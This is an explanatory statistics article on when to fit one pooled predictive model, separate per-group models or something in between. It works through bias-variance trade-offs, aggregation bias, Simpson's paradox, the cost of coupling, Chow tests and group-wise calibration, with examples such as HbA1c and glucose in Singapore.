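# Pooled, separate and mixed predictive models when subgroups follow different relationships

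## Pooled models and the ways groups can differ

A predictive model is a function that takes measurements of a case, called the inputs x, and estimates an outcome y that nobody has measured yet or that would be expensive to measure. People build most such models by fitting a function to past cases in which both x and y are known. Those cases usually come from more than one group, such as men and women or the patients of several hospitals. The builder can fit one model to everybody, fit one model per group, or do something in between. The choice matters most when the same inputs point to different outcomes in different groups. It is also hard, because a small group provides little data for learning how it differs.

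Blood sugar makes a convenient example. Glucose in the blood attaches itself to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, HbA1c, reflects a person's glucose over roughly three months. Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes. Suppose a clinic wants to estimate a patient's HbA1c from a single glucose reading after an overnight fast. The simplest model is a straight line, f(x) = a + bx, and the work consists of choosing a and b. For any candidate pair, take each of the n patients on record, subtract the line's prediction from the HbA1c that the laboratory measured, square the difference, and average:

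average error = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − f(x_i))²

Fitting, or training, means finding the a and b that make this average as small as possible. The model class is the set of functions that fitting can choose from. Here it contains all straight lines, and for a neural network it is far larger. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, explain that with no limit on the model class or the data, the function with the smallest squared error is the conditional expectation E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among all cases with input x. When the outcome is a yes or no coded as 1 or 0, such as whether a borrower repays, this average is the probability of a yes.

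A pooled model is one model fitted to the data of all groups together. Pooling is rarely a deliberate choice, since the data arrives as one table and the average is taken over every row. It is also an old practice. In 1692, William III of England was selling life annuities at a single price of fourteen times the annual payout, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe as too low for the young and too high for the old.

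### Three differences between groups

Write G for the group attribute, the recorded variable that says which group a case belongs to. The expected outcome given the inputs within one group is then

f_g(x) = E[Y | X = x, G = g]

and this is the group-specific relationship. In the clinic, f_g(5.6) for Malay patients is the average HbA1c of Malay patients whose fasting glucose is 5.6 mmol/l. Venkataraman, Kao and colleagues (2012), in *Ethnicity modifies the relation between fasting plasma glucose and HbA1c*, measured both quantities in 3,895 residents of Singapore with no known diabetes.

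| Group | People | Mean fasting glucose (mmol/l) | Mean HbA1c (%) | Rise in HbA1c per extra mmol/l of glucose (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,697 | 4.84 | 5.77 | 0.493 |
| Malay | 633 | 5.10 | 5.95 | 0.606 |
| Indian | 565 | 5.24 | 6.06 | 0.559 |

The means allow for age and sex; the slopes also hold waist size, blood fats and insulin resistance fixed. (The paper prints the Malay excess over the Chinese slope as 0.133, but its own confidence interval and predicted values fit 0.113, which the table above follows.)

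The glucose column shows a difference in inputs, with higher readings among the Malay and Indian participants. The HbA1c column shows a difference in the overall level of the outcome. Only the slopes show a difference in how the input relates to the outcome, which is what it means for the groups to follow different relationships.

A gap in average outcomes doesn't necessarily mean that groups follow different relationships. Indian participants averaged 0.29 points more HbA1c than Chinese participants, but they also averaged 0.40 mmol/l more glucose, and on the Chinese slope the extra glucose alone would add about 0.20 points. So, very roughly, two-thirds of the gap would exist even if both groups followed the same line. The rest is a difference in f_g. Part of that may be a fixed vertical distance between the lines, which is the mildest kind of different relationship under the definition.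 A difference in slope is more troublesome because adding a constant can't correct it. For example, the estimated HbA1c of Malay participants was 0.08 points higher than that of Chinese participants at a glucose of 5.6 mmol/l, and 0.24 points higher at 7.0, the diagnostic threshold for diabetes. Below about 5, it was lower than that of Chinese participants.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain how the choice of model depends on the way groups differ. If groups differ only in their inputs (covariate shift) and the model class is rich enough to contain the shared function, the best pooled predictor is also the best for every group. Adding the group attribute then brings no expected gain. If f_g differs between groups, the best predictor that ignores the group is no longer the best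 for each group, and including the attribute should help.

They also treat a case in which the outcome is more common in some groups than in others, but the inputs depend on the outcome in the same way in every group. For example, in each of two towns, 80% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, as do 10% of people without it. If 10% of residents have the disease in one town and 30% in the other, then 47% of people with the symptom are ill in the first town and 77% in the second. So f_g differs between the towns even though the disease produces the symptom at the same rate in both. A difference in the average outcome may therefore disappear after adjusting for the inputs, or it may reflect a difference in the relationship, and one cannot tell which from the averages alone.

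Groups can have very different outcomes at the same input. In *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*, Caleyachetty and colleagues (2021) used the health records of 1.47 million people in England to find the body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) at which each ethnic group has the same diabetes risk as White people at a BMI of 30, the usual cutoff for obesity. The review *Update on Obesity and Its Relationship to Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (2026) lists the equivalent BMIs as 28.1 for Black people, 26.9 for Chinese people, 26.6 for Arab people and 23.9 for South Asian people.

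### A shared part and a departure

Every model here has parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts (a and b for a line). Collect the parameters of group g in a list θ_g and split it in two:

θ_g = θ_0 + δ_g

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) use this split in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* to put most of the field's methods on one scale. θ_0 is the part that all groups share, and δ_g is group g's departure from it. For the Singapore slopes, θ_0 could be the average over all participants, 0.52, which makes the departures −0.03 for the Chinese group, +0.09 for the Malay group and +0.04 for the Indian group. Venkataraman and colleagues instead took the Chinese group as the reference, which makes its departure zero. The choice of θ_0 is a convention that changes the departures but not the θ_g.

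A fully pooled model sets every δ_g to zero. Separate models leave every δ_g free, so each group's parameters depend on that group's data and nothing else. Other methods lie between, and a charge on departures shows how. Choose θ_0 and all the δ_g to minimise

Σ_g (error on group g using θ_0 + δ_g) + λ × Σ_g |δ_g|²

Setting λ to zero gives separate models. As λ grows, the departures shrink towards zero and the model approaches the pooled one. Statisticians call this pull towards a shared value shrinkage. Bi and colleagues use a more general penalty that can also push some groups towards equal parameters or make departures vary smoothly from one group to the next.

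A single model can let groups differ in as many ways as its inputs allow, so position on the scale does not depend on the number of models fitted. The Singapore regression was one model fitted to everybody, but its inputs included the product of glucose and group membership, which let the slope for glucose vary by group.

### Bias and variance

Leaving δ_g free allows for real differences between groups, but it then has to be estimated, which is difficult when a group has little data. *Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, follows 36 runners in their fifties and sixties through 252 results in an annual ten-mile race, treating each runner as a group. One line fitted to all the results rises by only 0.27 minutes per year of age, and the slope's 80% interval includes zero, although almost every runner slowed down faster than that. (Pooling can even reverse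 a trend that holds in every group, which is Simpson's paradox.) Separate lines can rely too heavily on a few results. Runner 1 has only five, which happen to improve with age, and a line fitted to them predicts a time under 75 minutes at age 62. Given how the other 35 runners aged, a time between 75 and 85 minutes is more believable.

The pooled line suffers from bias and runner 1's own line from variance. Imagine collecting fresh training data many times over and refitting the model each time. Bias is the distance between the average of all those fits and the truth, and more data of the same sort does little to close it. Variance is the scatter of the fits around their own average, which arises because each fit has absorbed the accidents of its sample. Duarte and colleagues give the standard decomposition for squared error. For group g at input x, with f̄(x) as the average prediction over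 all the refits, it reads

expected error = noise + variance + (f̄(x) − f_g(x))²

Noise is the spread of outcomes among cases with identical inputs, and no model using those inputs can remove it. The other two terms, variance and squared bias, make up the group's excess error.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one group's average outcome differs from the shared average by 0.2, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the other groups are so large that the shared average is known almost exactly. Predicting this group's outcomes with the shared average adds a squared bias of 0.04 to the expected squared error. Predicting with the group's own average, estimated from n people, instead adds a variance of 1/n. With 10 people, that variance is 0.10, so the shared average predicts better even though it is wrong for this group. With 100 people, the variance is 0.01, and the group's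 own average predicts better. The two predict equally well at 25 people. A separate model is therefore justified only when the real difference between groups is large relative to the noise in estimating it.

For many models, variance grows with the flexibility of the model class, and statisticians long assumed that this was true in general. But Duarte and colleagues note that very large neural networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well, probably, they say, because the training procedure favours some of the many functions that fit the data over others. A large pooled model may therefore have less variance than one would expect from its parameter count.

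### Recorded and latent groups

So far G has always been recorded, meaning that the data has a column for it, such as sex, hospital or ethnicity. A latent group affects the relationship but has no column, like patients with an undiagnosed blood condition. One can compare f_g directly across recorded groups, but has to infer membership in latent groups from patterns in the data. Bi and colleagues warn that an inferred class is not necessarily a distinct population, and that clusters with clearly separated inputs may not differ in the outcome at all.

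In practice, the line between observed and latent groups is not sharp, because a model can sometimes infer the group from the other inputs. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) presents experiments from 2023 in which classifiers predicted a patient's group from a medical image alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.986 for sex from one set of chest X-rays but only 0.642 from photographs of the retina. Deleting the sex column from that X-ray dataset would therefore hide very little from a flexible model, while deleting it from the retinal dataset would make sex close to a latent group.

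### Aggregation bias

Machine learning researchers usually call this problem aggregation bias, a name from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). They define it as the bias that arises when a single model is used for groups with different conditional distributions p(Y|X). They also use HbA1c as an example. Its levels differ across ethnic groups and sexes in complex ways, so a single model that predicts diabetes complications is unlikely to be the best model for any group, even if the data include equal numbers from each. The revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), adds the example of social media posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where words that would suggest aggression elsewhere may be a local rapper's lyrics. "Bias" here means a source of harm rather than the statistical bias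 in the decomposition above, although a rigid pooled model will often show both.

The definition covers any difference in p(Y|X), whatever the cause, such as a different causal process or a missing input. Venkataraman and colleagues suggest that a fasting reading misses the rise in glucose after meals, so people in different groups with equal readings may have had unequal exposure to glucose. HbA1c could then respond to glucose in the same way in everyone. Missing inputs seem to be a common cause. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of differing relationships in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, meaning unmeasured factors that influence the outcome.

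Unequal measurement has the same effect. The case report *Major Discordance in Hemoglobin A1c Measurement in Sickle Cell Trait* (2026) describes a patient with an inherited haemoglobin variant that may interfere with some HbA1c tests. A group in which the variant is common could show one relationship at a laboratory whose test is affected and another at a laboratory whose test is not, even if the patients' biology is the same. Outcome labels can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. Jones and Glocker describe disease labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports more accurately in some languages than in others.

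Selection into the data is harder to spot. Suppose that in each of two towns, 10% of people with a given symptom have a disease. One town's hospital records everyone with the symptom. The other's records every ill patient but only half of the healthy ones, so the disease rate in its data is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. A separate model for the second town would reproduce that rate and overstate the risk for new patients. Pfohl and colleagues show that a group's best predictor stays valid when selection depends only on the inputs or only on the group, but not necessarily when selection depends on the outcome as well as the inputs or the group.

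## What a pooled model learns when groups follow different relationships

Suppose each group follows its own straight line, and a pooled model fits a single straight line to all the groups together. Unlimited data would remove the variance of that fit but not its bias, and the pooled line would generally match no group's own line. Which line the model learns depends on the groups' slopes, their sizes and the spread of their inputs.

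### The pooled slope as a weighted average

Take groups whose inputs all have the same mean, and measure x from that mean, so that the inputs of each group average zero. Give the groups a common intercept a. The expected outcome in group g is then

f_g(x) = a + β_g x

where β_g is the group's slope. Let group g have n_g cases and an input variance of v_g. Because x averages zero, the least-squares slope is the sum of x × y over all cases, divided by the sum of x² over all cases. Group g adds n_g v_g to the lower sum. To the upper sum it adds a × Σx + β_g × Σx², plus some noise that averages out. The first of these terms is zero and the second is n_g v_g β_g, so

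pooled slope = Σ_g n_g v_g β_g / Σ_g n_g v_g

The pooled slope is an average of the group slopes, with each group weighted by its size times its input variance. Variance matters because cases with inputs far from the mean affect the slope most. A group whose inputs barely vary therefore has little influence, even if it is large.

Juodis and Weidner (2026), in *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects*, trace this econometric result to a 1998 paper by Joshua Angrist and generalize it. If the regression includes an indicator for each group, the formula holds even when the groups' input means differ. The indicators let the level vary by group, but the regression still has one averaged slope. For an input that is either 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out that groups in which the input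 splits evenly therefore get the most weight. If half of the patients at one hospital take a drug and 5% do at another hospital of equal size, the variances are 0.25 and 0.0475, so the first hospital gets about five times the weight of the second.

In the Singapore data, 69% of the participants were Chinese. If glucose varied equally within each ethnic group, a single slope would therefore lie much closer to the Chinese slope than to the Malay one.

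### Who bears the error

A more extreme example makes the consequences easier to see. Let 900 cases follow a slope of +1 and 100 cases a slope of −1, with inputs of mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The pooled slope is

(900 × 1 − 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.8

At input x, a line with slope b misses a group's true line by (b − β_g)x. The average of x² is 1, so the group's excess error is simply (b − β_g)². For the pooled slope this gives (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 in the large group and (0.8 + 1)² = 3.24 in the small one. The overall figure is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. Other slopes divide the error differently:

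| Slope of the single line | Excess error, large group | Excess error, small group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| +0.8 (pooled fit) | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 3.60 |

A model with a slope of zero ignores x and predicts the overall average for everyone. It would predict poorly for the large group, but for the small group it would predict better than the pooled model does.

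This would not be visible in the overall error. Suppose outcomes scatter around each group's line with a variance of 1. The pooled model's overall squared error is 1.36, compared with 2 for ignoring the input and 1 for the best possible prediction, so the model looks reasonably good even though its error within the small group is 4.24.

For any two groups with input variance 1 and slopes that differ by Δ, let p be the larger group's share of cases. The pooled slope differs from the larger group's slope by (1 − p)Δ and from the smaller group's by pΔ. Their excess errors are therefore (1 − p)²Δ² and p²Δ², and the overall excess error is p(1 − p)Δ². As the smaller group shrinks, the overall excess error goes to zero while the smaller group's rises towards Δ². *Detection Boundaries for Panel Slope Homogeneity Tests Under Small-Group Heterogeneity* (2025) treats this situation for panel data,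 in which each person or firm contributes many observations, and proves that the pooled slope still converges to the dominant group's slope. The pooled slope can therefore be a good estimate for the dominant group while remaining a poor one for the others.

A group's weight also depends on the variance of its inputs. If the small group's inputs had a variance of 9 instead of 1, its weight would be 100 × 9 = 900, equal to that of the large group, and the pooled slope would be zero.

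### Simpson's paradox

When the groups have different average inputs, the pooled slope also reflects the differences between group averages, which can outweigh the slopes within the groups. In the made-up data below, y rises by exactly 1 for each unit of x in both groups.

| Group | x | y | Prediction of the pooled line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 7.1 |
| A | 2 | 7 | 6.4 |
| A | 3 | 8 | 5.7 |
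| B | 5 | 2 | 4.3 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 2.9 |

The pooled line has a slope of −0.71. To see where this number comes from, split the spread of x into two parts. Within the groups, the squared distances from the group means add up to 4, and the slope there is +1. Between the groups, the squared distances of the group means from the overall mean add up to 24 (counting each mean once per case), and the line through the two group averages, (2, 7) and (6, 3), has a slope of −1. The pooled slope is the weighted average of the two:

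(4 × 1 + 24 × (−1)) / 28 = −0.71

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects about half a century earlier. It can occur even when the groups have the same slope. Here, f_A(x) = x + 5 and f_B(x) = x − 3 differ only by a constant.

Whether the negative slope is an error depends on what the model is for. Someone who sees x but not the group should expect a lower y when x is high, because cases with a high x come from group B. The pooled line uses x partly as a stand-in for the group. But it ranks the members of each group in reverse order, and it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how raising x affects a given case.

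In a well-known real example, the input is the applicant's sex and the group is the university department. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found in 1975 that women tended to apply to departments with low admission rates. After allowing for department, they found a small bias in favour of women.

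### Classification and the larger group

Minimizing squared error produces a compromise between groups, though it may favor one of them. A classifier that must answer yes or no can't compromise on any single combination of inputs, so a slim majority can decide the answer for everyone. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs and two groups that follow opposite patterns. The cells give the number of training cases with a positive and a negative outcome.

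| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Group A: positive / negative | Group B: positive / negative | Pooled: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50 / 101 | 100 / 50 | 150 / 151 |
| Each of the other three pairs | 101 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 151 / 150 |

The best classifier for group A predicts a negative outcome at (0, 0) and a positive one elsewhere, and it is wrong for about 33% of the group. The best classifier for group B makes the opposite prediction for every pair of inputs and has the same error rate. Group A has 604 cases and group B has 600. At every pair, the outcome predicted by group A's classifier is more common in the pooled data by one case, so the pooled classifier is the best one for A and the worst possible for B, where its error rate is 67%. Two more cases with the opposite outcome at each pair would make the pooled classifier the best one for B and the worst for A.

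Requiring equal accuracy in both groups removes the gap between them by making A worse off, and leaves both with 50% error when each group's own best classifier has 33%. Any prediction for a given pair of inputs is wrong for about a third of one group and two-thirds of the other, so the two groups' error rates always add up to about 100%, and making them equal means 50% for each. A classifier that predicts a positive outcome only at (1, 1) achieves this, since it agrees with A's best classifier at two of the four pairs and with B's at the other two.

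If the pooled model reported probabilities instead of answers, it would estimate the chance of a positive outcome at almost exactly 50% for every pair of inputs. This estimate is correct for the two groups combined but doesn't help predict outcomes within either group.

### The cost of coupling

How much accuracy can a single model lose in general? Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, answer with a quantity that they call the cost of coupling. Fix a model class C, such as all linear functions, and a loss, meaning a rule that scores each error. For a distribution D of inputs, groups and outcomes, let L_D be the expected loss. Then

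cost of coupling = max over D of [ min L_D(one model c from C) − min L_D(one model c_g from C for each group) ]

The first minimum is the loss of the best single model in the class, and the second is the loss when each group can have its own model. The maximum over D is the largest difference between these losses on any data. The single model can use the group attribute as an input, so any difference comes from the limits of the model class and not from withholding that attribute.

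Dwork and colleagues prove that, with two groups and yes-or-no inputs, this cost is at least 1/4 for each of three common model classes. The first is linear regression, scored by squared error. The other two are linear separators and decision trees with a limited number of leaves, both scored by error rate. A linear separator is a classifier that divides cases by a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

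The proof for the linear models needs only one input x and the group attribute g, each of which is 0 or 1. All four combinations are equally likely, and y is 1 when x and g differ and 0 when they are the same. In group 0, y equals x, and in group 1, y equals 1 − x. Both relationships are linear, so two separate linear models make no errors. Over both groups together, however, y is uncorrelated with x and with g. The best linear regression therefore gives both a coefficient of zero and predicts 1/2 for everyone, with a squared error of 1/4. This is the largest increase in error that pooling can cause for linear regression, because a constant prediction of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 for any yes-or-no outcome. If x and g are the coordinates of a square, the positive cases lie at two opposite corners. No straight line can separate them from the other two, so a linear separator misclassifies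 at least a quarter of cases.

A decision tree tests inputs one at a time and makes a prediction at the end of each path, called a leaf. For trees with at most 2^s leaves, the proof uses an outcome that depends on whether an odd or even number of s + 1 inputs equal 1, one of them being the group attribute. Within a group, that attribute is fixed, so a tree with 2^s leaves can test the other s inputs and predict without error. A single tree for both groups would have to test all s + 1. Any leaf reached after at least s + 1 tests covers at most 1/2^(s+1) of the cases, so 2^s such leaves cover at most half of them. The remaining cases, at least half, reach leaves where some relevant input is untested and the prediction is right only half the time. The overall error is therefore at least 1/4. A tree of unlimited size over yes-or-no inputs has no cost of coupling, because it can test the group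 attribute first and then use a different subtree for each group.

A positive cost forces a trade-off between groups, and the argument is short. Call the cost κ and take a distribution on which the single model loses that much. Let c_g* be the best model in the class for group g, L_g the loss within that group, and π_g the group's share of the population. For every single model c in the class,

Σ_g π_g × [ L_g(c) − L_g(c_g*) ] ≥ κ

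The left side is a weighted average of the groups' gaps, where a group's gap is its loss under c minus its loss under its own best model in the class. Since the average is at least κ, at least one group's gap must be too. So whichever single model the builder chooses, some group could reduce its loss by κ or more with a different model from the same class. If the builder then uses that group's best model for everyone, its gap falls to zero, but the inequality still holds, so another group's gap must be at least κ. Reweighting the data or adding a fairness constraint may change which group has a gap this large, but some group will have one as long as the result is a single model from this class.

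This is a worst case. The maximum is taken over all distributions, and the proof uses one in which two groups have mirror-image relationships, which must be rare in practice. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and proposes a measure that depends on the actual data distribution. This "benefit of splitting" compares the worst-off group's loss under the best single model, which doesn't see the group attribute, with the worst-off group's loss under separate models. If the groups have the same distribution of inputs and loss is the absolute distance from the true probability, the benefit is exactly half the average difference between the groups' probabilities. For example, if one group's risk is 20 percentage points higher at every input, the best single model leaves the worst-off group with an average error of 10 points, which neither more data nor a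 more flexible model would reduce.

### A survival model with opposite effects

The averaging is easy to derive for linear regression, but other kinds of model do something similar. Madjar, Ickstadt and colleagues (2021), in *Combining heterogeneous subgroups with graph-structured variable selection priors for Cox regression*, tested it with a Cox model of how long patients survive. A Cox model estimates the hazard, the momentary risk of death among patients still alive, as a baseline risk multiplied by exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …). With β = 1.5, one extra unit of an input multiplies the hazard by about 4.5, and with β = −1.5 it divides the hazard by the same amount.

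The inputs were real measurements of 20 proteins in 212 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The researchers randomly divided the patients into two equal subgroups and simulated survival times from effects they chose. Two proteins had an effect of 1.5 in one subgroup and −1.5 in the other. Six had an effect of 2 in one subgroup and none in the other, three had an effect of −2 in both, and the remaining nine had no effect. Over ten random splits into training and test data, the pooled model averaged the effects across the subgroups and predicted survival clearly worse than separate models did. It also did worse than the researchers' own method, which shares information between subgroups. The separate models failed to identify some of the opposite and shared effects.

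Another simulation in the same paper used artificial gene data with 50 to 150 patients in each of two subgroups. Some genes mattered in only one subgroup, and three had the same effect in both. The pooled model had twice as much data on the shared effects as a separate model, but it underestimated them more, which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that leaving real differences between patients out of a Cox model tends to pull the remaining effects towards zero. If so, fitting one set of effects to two groups can also distort the effects they share.

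These simulations used large differences on purpose. Madjar and Rahnenführer's *Weighted Cox regression for the prediction of heterogeneous patient subgroups* (2020) compared a combined model with one that weights patients by their likely relevance to a subgroup. The weighted model outperformed the combined one when the differences between subgroups became larger. Even then, most of the study's survival predictions were not much better than chance.

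### When pooling costs nothing

For two groups, a single formula covers most of the cases above. At a given input x, let p(x) be the share of cases that belong to group 1. A pooled model that doesn't see the group attribute does best, under squared error, by predicting the average outcome at x, which is p(x) f₁(x) + (1 − p(x)) f₀(x). The average excess error at that input is then

p(x) × (1 − p(x)) × (f₁(x) − f₀(x))²

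In the example with slopes of +1 and −1, p(x) is 0.9 everywhere and the slopes differ by 2, which gives 0.09 × 4x². This averages 0.36, exactly the excess error of the pooled straight line. A neural network trained on the same inputs could do no better, because the best prediction without the group attribute is already a straight line. Wang and colleagues derive a closely related result for probabilities. Under squared error, the benefit of splitting equals the largest average that this expression can reach as the proportions of the two groups vary.

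The expression is zero when f₁(x) = f₀(x), as under covariate shift, or when p(x) is 0 or 1, which means that the input reveals the group. In the second case, the relationships can differ by any amount, because the groups never share an input and a single function can follow f₁ where group 1 lies and f₀ where group 0 lies. In the Simpson's paradox table, for example, every x below 4 belongs to group A and every x above 4 to group B, so a function that equals x + 5 below 4 and x − 3 above 4 fits all six cases without using the group label.

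A straight line can't make that jump, so the second situation only helps if the model class is flexible enough. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two groups whose inputs follow bell curves centred at −μ and μ, with a standard deviation of 1. In the first group the outcome is positive when x is above −μ, and in the second when x is below μ. One threshold can classify either group perfectly, but any single threshold used for both is wrong for at least half of one group. If the class contains intervals, the model can predict a positive outcome between −μ and μ, and the only errors are the cases that fall beyond the other group's centre. These make up about 2% of each group when μ = 1 and almost none when μ = 3.

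Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions than intervals can. For networks with one hidden layer of k units, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the benefit of splitting. The bound has two parts. One shrinks to zero as the groups' inputs become fully distinct, and the other shrinks in proportion to 1/√k if the function the network has to approximate is smooth enough. So a large enough network that can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, like the classifiers in Jones and Glocker's primer, could in principle apply a different relationship to each sex without being given sex as an input.

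When the inputs usually reveal the group, a pooled model can be close to the best possible on average but still predict poorly for the few members of a small group who look like everyone else. Suppose that 99% of the cases at some input belong to group 1, and that the two groups' probabilities differ by 0.5 there. The average excess error at that input is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.0025. But the pooled prediction almost equals group 1's probability, so the excess error for the other 1% of cases is (0.99 × 0.5)², or about 0.245, nearly a hundred times as much. Recording the group attribute and giving it to a sufficiently flexible model removes this problem in principle, because p is then always 0 or 1.

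## Testing whether the relationship differs between groups

With real data, the true relationship in each group is unknown, so an analyst has to judge from noisy samples whether the relationships differ. Lines fitted to two groups will almost never coincide exactly, even if the true lines do. To check whether a gap is more than noise, the analyst can test whether the coefficients differ, look at the pooled model's errors within each group, or compare candidate models on new cases.

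### The Chow test and interaction terms

The classic test for linear regression comes from Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, who wanted to know whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. With enough observations in both groups, the test compares one regression for everybody with one regression per group. Separate regressions can't fit the data worse, because they have more coefficients to adjust. The test therefore measures whether they reduce the error by more than chance would:

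F = [(S_pooled − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2k)]

S_pooled is the sum of squared errors of the pooled regression, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate regressions, and k is the number of coefficients in each regression. The numerator of F is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient. The denominator is the noise variance, estimated from the separate fits. If the groups share the same coefficients, F is usually close to 1.

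Gould, in *Computing the Chow statistic*, simulated 100 cases from y = 4x₁ − 2x₂ plus noise and 80 cases from y = −2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise. The pooled regression explained only 0.4% of the variance, as if the inputs were useless, while the first group's own regression explained 28%. With three coefficients (an intercept and two slopes), the test gives

F = [(5,587.3 − 398.2 − 4,745.2) / 3] / [(398.2 + 4,745.2) / 174] = 148.0 / 29.6 = 5.0

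If the groups had equal coefficients, an F this large would occur about 0.24% of the time.

A single regression with interaction terms gives the same answer. Let g be 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, and fit

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + c₀g + c₁(g × x₁) + c₂(g × x₂)

The three c coefficients are the second group's departures from the first. This regression makes the same predictions as the two separate ones, so the joint F-test that all three departures are zero also gives 5.0, but it also lets one examine each departure. In Gould's data, the estimated departure for x₁ is −6.4, with a p-value of 0.015. The estimated departure for x₂ is 4.9, with a p-value of 0.096, which is not significant at the 5% level even though the true difference is 5. A model builder who cares only about slopes can leave c₀ out of the joint test.

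The F-test assumes that outcomes vary equally around both groups' regression lines. Gould's example violates this assumption. The residual variances are 4.1 and 61.6, but the interaction regression estimates a single variance of 29.6 for both groups. It therefore understates the uncertainty about the difference between the groups' x₁ coefficients, giving a standard error of 2.62, compared with 2.91 when the standard errors from the separate regressions are combined.

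Unequal variances distort the test more when the group sizes also differ. In a regression with only an intercept, the test compares the two groups' averages. If one group has 900 cases with noise variance 1 and the other has 100 cases with noise variance 4, the estimated common variance is about 1.3. The test therefore calculates the variance of the difference between the averages as 1.3 × (1/900 + 1/100), or 0.014, when the correct figure is 1/900 + 4/100, or 0.041. A test designed to have a 5% false positive rate would have a rate of about 25%. If the small group's noise variance were 0.25 instead, false positives would almost disappear, but the test would also miss many real differences.

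When the groups are the same size, the two errors cancel in this simple case. This is probably why the correction hardly matters in a second example, from Gould's *Pooling data and performing Chow tests in linear regression*. The groups have 74 and 71 cases, and weighting each case by the inverse of its group's residual variance changes F only from 309 to 317. This weighted version is a Wald test, which allows the variances to differ but has its own false-alarm problems in small samples. Namba's *Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break under Possible Heteroscedasticity* found that the test improves substantially with bootstrapping, which uses artificial samples to work out how large the statistic gets by chance. Giles and Lieberman (1991) instead derived limits on how far unequal variances can shift the Chow test's true false-alarm rate.

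A significant result can also come from a model class that is too narrow. Suppose y = x² in both groups, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 1 to 2 in the other. The best straight line has a slope of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. With enough data, the Chow test will reject equal coefficients, although both groups follow the same curve. Curved terms are therefore worth adding to the regression before testing for group differences.

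### Residuals and calibration by group

A residual is the actual outcome minus the prediction. Among cases in group g with input x, the average residual of a pooled model f is f_g(x) − f(x), so plotting residuals against each input, separately by group, shows where the model is wrong. A single average per group can hide these errors. In the earlier example with slopes of +1 and −1 and a pooled slope of 0.8, x averages zero in both groups, so the residuals do too. But they rise by 0.2 per unit of x in the large group and fall by 1.8 per unit in the small one.

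For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual check is calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates, so that, for example, 30% of the cases given a 30% probability turn out positive. Plotting the observed rate against the predicted probability for each group shows whether the same prediction means the same risk in all of them. Pfohl and colleagues point out that the groups' curves coincide if and only if knowing the group adds no information about the outcome once the predicted probability is known. This holds for the best pooled model if all groups follow the same relationship. If the curves of a well-fitted pooled model differ, the groups probably follow different relationships.

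A pooled model can be calibrated in every group even when the groups follow opposite relationships. In the example from Dwork and colleagues' proof, where y equals x in one group and 1 − x in the other, the pooled linear regression predicts 1/2 for everyone. This prediction is perfectly calibrated in both groups because half of each group has the outcome. Multicalibration, which requires calibration across many overlapping groups, would not reveal the difference either unless some of those groups were also defined by x.

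### Comparing models on held-out data

Many flexible models have no coefficients that one could sensibly test. For these, the builder can hold out some cases, fit a pooled model, a model with interaction terms and separate models to the rest, and compare their errors on each group's held-out cases. If the interaction model or the separate model has clearly lower error than the pooled one for some group, either that group follows a different relationship or the pooled model is too rigid to fit a shared one. If a separate model has higher error than the pooled one, the relationships may be the same, or the group may have too few cases to estimate its own.

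The error has to be reported by group, because a lower overall error can hide higher errors in some groups. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives a historical example, comparing logistic regressions trained on census data with and without indicators for sex, race and immigration status. On 24,720 held-out people, the indicators reduced the overall error rate from 19.5% to 19.3% but increased it for six of the eight groups. For non-white male residents the error rose from 21.6% to 24.4%, while for white male residents it fell from 22.1% to 19.3%. Two of the six groups had seemed to benefit in the training data, so relying on that data alone would have been misleading. Some of these changes are surely noise, since several groups had only a few hundred people.

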